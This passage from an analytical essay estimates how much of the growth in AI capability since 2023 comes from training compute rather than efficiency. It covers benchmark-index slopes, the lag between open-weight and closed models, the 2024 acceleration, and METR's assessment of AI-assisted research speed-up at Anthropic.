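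They repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, with DeepSeek-V3 replacing GPT-4.5 as the best model, and again found that compute contributed most, at 1.5 log-odds. But Epoch AI's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is only four times that for Llama 2 70B, which reduces the contribution to 0.5. The two models' scores, 30.2 and 73.2 percent, are 1.8 log-odds apart, so compute accounts for about a quarter of the rise.

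### Which model counts as the frontier

The capability index gives similar results for these models. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates with the central slope of 3.9.

| From | To | Compute growth | Rise in index | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 | 469-fold | 24.6 | 98% |
| Llama 2 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.1-fold | 20.0 | 27% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 18-fold | 11.8 | 96% |
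| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6-fold | 16.1 | 11% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored four points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. Claude's training compute is uncertain, but even at the top of Epoch AI's range, 10^26 FLOP, compute's share would be only 38 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the computation used for that reasoning. Their result therefore describes progress in models that answer without extended reasoning, although reasoning models took the lead during the last months of their sample.

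The comparison also shows why an industry account has to measure capability and compute on the same models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that the models with the most training compute are not always the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year.

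Threefold growth over two and a half years is 0.44 log units a year, compared with 1.50 in the central calculation of the efficiency residual. Substituting the lower figure and keeping everything else the same raises the residual from 5.9-fold to 17-fold a year. An analyst who pairs the best model's score with the largest model's compute would attribute some progress to compute when it came from a more efficient lab taking the lead or from longer answers.

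### How fast ideas spread

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives some evidence of how fast spillovers happen. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the frontier from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Requiring the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher lengthens the lag to six months. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

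The average gap in 2026 was 8 index points, which at a slope of 3.9 equals a 7.8-fold difference in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model developers as having about a tenth as much compute as frontier labs. If their training runs are also a tenth of the size, the difference in compute alone could explain the lag, and the two groups would be about equally efficient. Either ideas spreading within months or independent discoveries would produce this pattern.

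The history of particular techniques helps separate these explanations. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure model, within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run might take three months, which would leave about one month of a four-month lag to work out a rival's method. Some followers had therefore probably already started similar research, or used faster routes such as training on the rival's outputs. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's abilities into another model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

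Labs that copy others still need to run experiments, which take most of the research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier labs also read smaller rivals' papers and study their open models, so the weight w(leader) in the earlier example is probably above zero.

The lag is only a rough measure of spillovers, partly because open-weight models do relatively better on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained for the public tests. However, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and faults in those services could exaggerate the lag on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a furniture assembly test on which the lag was about seven months.

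Closed labs also keep some of their best models private, so followers may be further behind the true frontier than public scores suggest. The lag can also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that it grows each time a leading lab makes an advance and shrinks as others reproduce that advance. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot released an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks.

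Finally, the lag depends on which companies release their weights. If a frontier lab released the weights of its best model tomorrow, the measured lag would fall to zero before any other lab had learned anything from it.

### Choosing the level

A lab-level account suits questions about one lab's decisions, such as how much its research budget contributes to progress. It should include other labs' research as a separate input, or at least state that the residual includes ideas borrowed from them. An industry-level account suits questions about the overall pace of the frontier, such as the effect of a chip shortage that slows every lab. It should count the effort of every lab whose ideas reach the frontier, including labs that never lead.

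The efficiency and effort figures should also both describe one lab or both describe the whole industry. Worldwide computing capacity, for example, is a poor measure of one lab's effort if that lab is growing much faster than the rest.

An estimate of how research effort affects progress also does not carry over from one level to the other. Suppose a lab's efficiency growth is proportional to

(own effort)^0.3 × (other labs' effort)^0.2

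With these illustrative exponents, a lab's efficiency growth rises by a factor of 1.23 if it alone doubles its effort, and by a factor of 1.41 if every lab does. An analyst who used the industry-wide figure would therefore overestimate how fast one lab could advance with AI research assistants that its rivals lack.

The reverse error arises when a government considers restricting one lab. A lab-level account might show that halving the leading lab's effort would greatly slow that lab's progress. But the industry frontier would slow only until another lab overtook the leader, which could happen within months if the nearest rival is close behind.

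## Applying the accounts to the faster progress since 2024

Measured AI capability has risen faster since the spring of 2024. An analyst can compare the growth of the index with the growth of training compute before and after that date to investigate whether larger inputs or higher productivity caused the change.

### How reliable the break is

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at one date, which they estimated from the data. Frontier models gained 0.352 original index units per year before April 2024 and 0.689 per year afterwards, or 1.95 times as much. Under their detection rule, the later slope must be more than twice the earlier one, so this break narrowly fails to count as an acceleration.

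Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It still reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, with a range of 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a real doubling and a steady trend are equally likely beforehand, and the method never misses a real doubling, a positive result raises the probability of a real doubling only from 50 to 72 percent. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can confirm.

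Some other evidence points the same way. The same method, applied to sparser data going back to 2019, gives a 1.7-fold acceleration in mid-2024. METR's time horizon also began to grow faster that year, although Epoch AI puts that acceleration at only 40 percent and dates it to October. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of faster progress in three of them: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These three measures overlap in the models and skills they cover, so they are not independent evidence.

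Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year on the published index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

The faster pace continued into autumn 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, a rise of about 15 points a year. The data site Globaia reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, which would make the pace since GPT-5 about 19 points a year. One model is not enough to show that progress has accelerated further, but more than two years of faster growth make it less likely that the 2024 break was only noise.

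### The residual if compute growth did not change

The simplest calculation assumes that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, or 1.50 on a natural-log scale. With the average slope of 0.168, the efficiency residual is

before the break: 0.352 / 0.168 − 1.50 = 0.59, or 1.8-fold a year

after the break: 0.689 / 0.168 − 1.50 = 2.60, or 13-fold a year

Compute grew at the same rate in both periods, so the whole increase in capability growth falls in the residual, the part that compute does not explain. Capability growth roughly doubled, but the residual rose 4.4-fold in log units, and compute's share of capability growth fell from 72 to 37 percent.

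An analyst can instead assume that efficiency growth never changed. Compute growth must then explain the additional 0.337 index units a year, which requires multiplying its yearly growth factor by e^(0.337/k). The next table gives both calculations. The index growth and slopes are measured, but the constant 4.5-fold compute growth is an assumption.

| Slope k | Efficiency growth before | Efficiency growth after | Increase needed in compute's yearly growth factor | Resulting compute growth a year |
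|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 4.2-fold | 69-fold | 17 times | 75-fold |
| 0.168 (family average) | 1.8-fold | 13-fold | 7.4 times | 33-fold |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 1.3-fold | 7.0-fold | 5.4 times | 24-fold |
| 0.28 (6.5 published points) | 0.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.3 times | 15-fold |

The last row uses Cunningham and colleagues' slope, which makes the break easiest to explain with compute. With Epoch AI's rounded figures of 8 and 15 published points, the required factor is slightly lower, at 2.9. But this slope implies that algorithms became about 20 percent less efficient each year before the break. That is hard to believe, and it is another reason to think 6.5 is too high.

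Even a smaller acceleration would change the residual a great deal. If the later pace was 0.689 and the acceleration was 1.7-fold, efficiency growth rose by a factor of 5.4 at the average slope. If the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, as it was for the time horizon, efficiency growth rose by a factor of 3.2.

### Whether compute grew fast enough

GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that compute did not grow this fast. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months before GPT-5. If GPT-5 used around a fifth of Grok 4's compute, then by Epoch AI's figures it used about 10^26 FLOP, roughly a quarter of what GPT-4.5 used.

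At the average slope, compute would have had to grow 33-fold a year to explain the break. If leading models in April 2024 used about as much compute as GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP), a leading model would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by GPT-5's release sixteen months later. GPT-5 probably used about a twentieth of that. Even the slope of 6.5 published points would require about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is seven times the estimate for GPT-5 and more than Epoch AI's figure for any known model of the time.

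GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 on the original index, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At the average slope, the difference equals a 28-fold increase in effective compute. If GPT-5 used a quarter of the training compute, its efficiency was roughly a hundred times higher. This gain doesn't measure the rate of progress over the five months between the two releases, because GPT-5 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.5 does not. Still, the comparison shows that a model can move the frontier by about a year's normal progress while using less training compute than its predecessor.

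Ho similarly observed in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If compute growth for the most capable models slowed after the break, the residual rose by more than the table shows.

Under the research account, larger research inputs cannot explain the jump either. Research effort grew about threefold a year over roughly this period, based on the earlier estimates for staff and compute. If the return to research had stayed constant, a 4.4-fold rise in gA would have required the growth rate of effort to rise 4.4-fold too, from threefold to about 125-fold a year. AI assistants are unlikely to have made up the difference in 2024, since Cunningham and colleagues find no conclusive gain even in early 2025. Either the return to research rose sharply or the residual includes gains that did not come from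 research effort.

### Competing explanations for the larger residual

One possibility is that reasoning models were a large, genuine advance in methods. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model, and Epoch AI best fits the three accelerating measures with separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. At first glance, the size of the advance is also about right. At the average slope, the faster pace between April 2024 and GPT-5's release added the equivalent of a 14-fold gain in efficiency. The roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models would account for 86 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

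But a one-off gain cannot explain why the frontier kept rising at the faster rate for another year. On the published index, an additional 7 points a year from April 2024 to September 2026 corresponds to a more than 70-fold gain at the central slope of 3.9. A single tenfold advance explains only about half of those additional points. Developers would have had to keep finding similarly important improvements or keep spending more on the new methods.

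The fitted break also comes about five months before the first reasoning models. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because two joined lines cannot represent a sudden jump and may place the bend too early when the data contain one.

A second explanation is that inputs grew faster, but the usual compute figures leave out some of that growth. By the omitted-input rule, if the analyst counts only pretraining, a rise in post-training's share of compute inflates the residual. A rise from 2 to 50 percent between the break and GPT-5 would explain a quarter of the additional efficiency at the average slope. Explaining all of it would require the share to reach about 93 percent.

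Longer answers could matter more. Under the earlier illustrative slopes, where compute per answer has a third of the effect of training compute, a hundredfold increase in compute per answer would raise apparent efficiency 4.6-fold, or 57 percent of the additional gain. There are no public data on how much compute per answer grew or how strongly it affects the index, so the calculation only shows that this omitted input could be large enough to matter. This explanation also overlaps with the first, because the tenfold estimate for reasoning models already includes the benefit of longer answers.

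The compute slope may also have become steeper. If efficiency had continued to grow 1.8-fold a year and compute 4.5-fold, k would have had to rise from 0.168 to 0.33, well above any of the family estimates. The LLaMA 3.1 models, which came out a few months after the break, have the flattest slope of the three families, but they are not reasoning models. Ho's newsletter cites experiments by Khatri and others (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But a steeper slope helps most when compute is growing quickly, and Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for a year in which compute barely grew. Better data could also make the slope steeper. Ho and colleagues did not have enough frontier models at different scales to test this.

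Finally, the benchmarks may favour the skills that developers have recently learned to train. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and these are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure, and that this could affect trends such as the 2024 acceleration.

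The 0.12-unit gap that Ho and colleagues found between benchmarks that companies report and those they do not suggests how large the bias could be. If the entire gap had opened between the break and GPT-5, it would have added 0.09 units a year, about a quarter of the acceleration. But the gap could be due to chance, and the test cannot detect a bias that both groups share, such as too many mathematics problems. Scores in 2026 still depend on the skill tested. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on its mathematics index but 164 on its software-engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

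These explanations can all be partly true. The compute data are strong evidence against a simple increase in training compute as the cause of the 2024 break. They cannot show how much of the larger residual came from better methods, because longer answers and better-targeted data would also raise the residual.

### Acceleration caused by AI research assistants

AI assistants are a more plausible cause of any further acceleration in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated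 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It still did not claim a doubling. In a later system card, for Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7-fold.

METR published its own findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That baseline period falls almost entirely after the 2024 break, so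 the speedup may be a second acceleration.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR fitted slopes of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since, according to Globaia. The ratio, 1.9, is higher than in the Haiku card mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

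When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One interpretation is that Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, so part of its later progress was catching up. Another is that rivals trained their earlier models more for these benchmarks, which inflated those models' scores and made the rivals' later progress look slower than it was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

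For these slopes, the capability account gives efficiency growth that is hard to believe. If one point on Anthropic's index equals one on Epoch AI's, and compute again grew 4.5-fold a year, the central slope of 3.9 implies that efficiency growth rose from 10-fold to about 380-fold a year. Even the upper slope of 5.1 gives 65-fold after October 2025. Probably either a slope estimated from LLaMA models does not apply to Anthropic's newest models, or the index exaggerates their improvement.

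A faster pace at a company that uses AI also does not show that AI caused all of the increase. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. On METR's central figures, progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone made progress 1.72 times as fast.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, with faster growth of training compute ruled out, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but do not explain why it lasted. The public cannot check how METR reached the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, in a statement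 printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes could help other developers go faster.

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic then changed its position and said in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

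A doubling in one year is also too short a record to show a self-reinforcing loop, in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia cites an analysis by the newsletter Scheme which found that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as such a loop does. Over the following year, progress would stay at its new pace after a jump but accelerate again in a loop.

### What the missing compute figures leave open

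Approximate compute estimates for 2024 and 2025 are enough to reject the claim that larger training runs caused the whole acceleration. Even this rough test is impossible for the closed models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, equivalent to a 60-fold increase in effective compute at the central slope, but OpenAI has not published either model's training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted only that GPT-6 would probably use at least as much as GPT-4.5. The ratios in the next table are therefore illustrative.

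| Astra's training compute relative to GPT-5 | Efficiency gain | Compute's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12-fold | 39% |
| 15 times | 4.0-fold | 66% |
| 50 times | 1.2-fold | 95% |

The two scores fit every row equally well. The first row describes a company that made rapid progress in methods, and the last describes one that mostly built a larger model. If GPT-5 used about 10^26 FLOP, the last row implies that Astra used 5 × 10^27.

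A single total for each model would narrow the range, but separating better methods from longer answers also requires the average compute per answer on the benchmarks. Testing for a steeper slope requires several sizes of model trained with the same recipe. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data does not fill these gaps for the industry, because METR's conclusion about compute covers only Anthropic, and only since October 2025.
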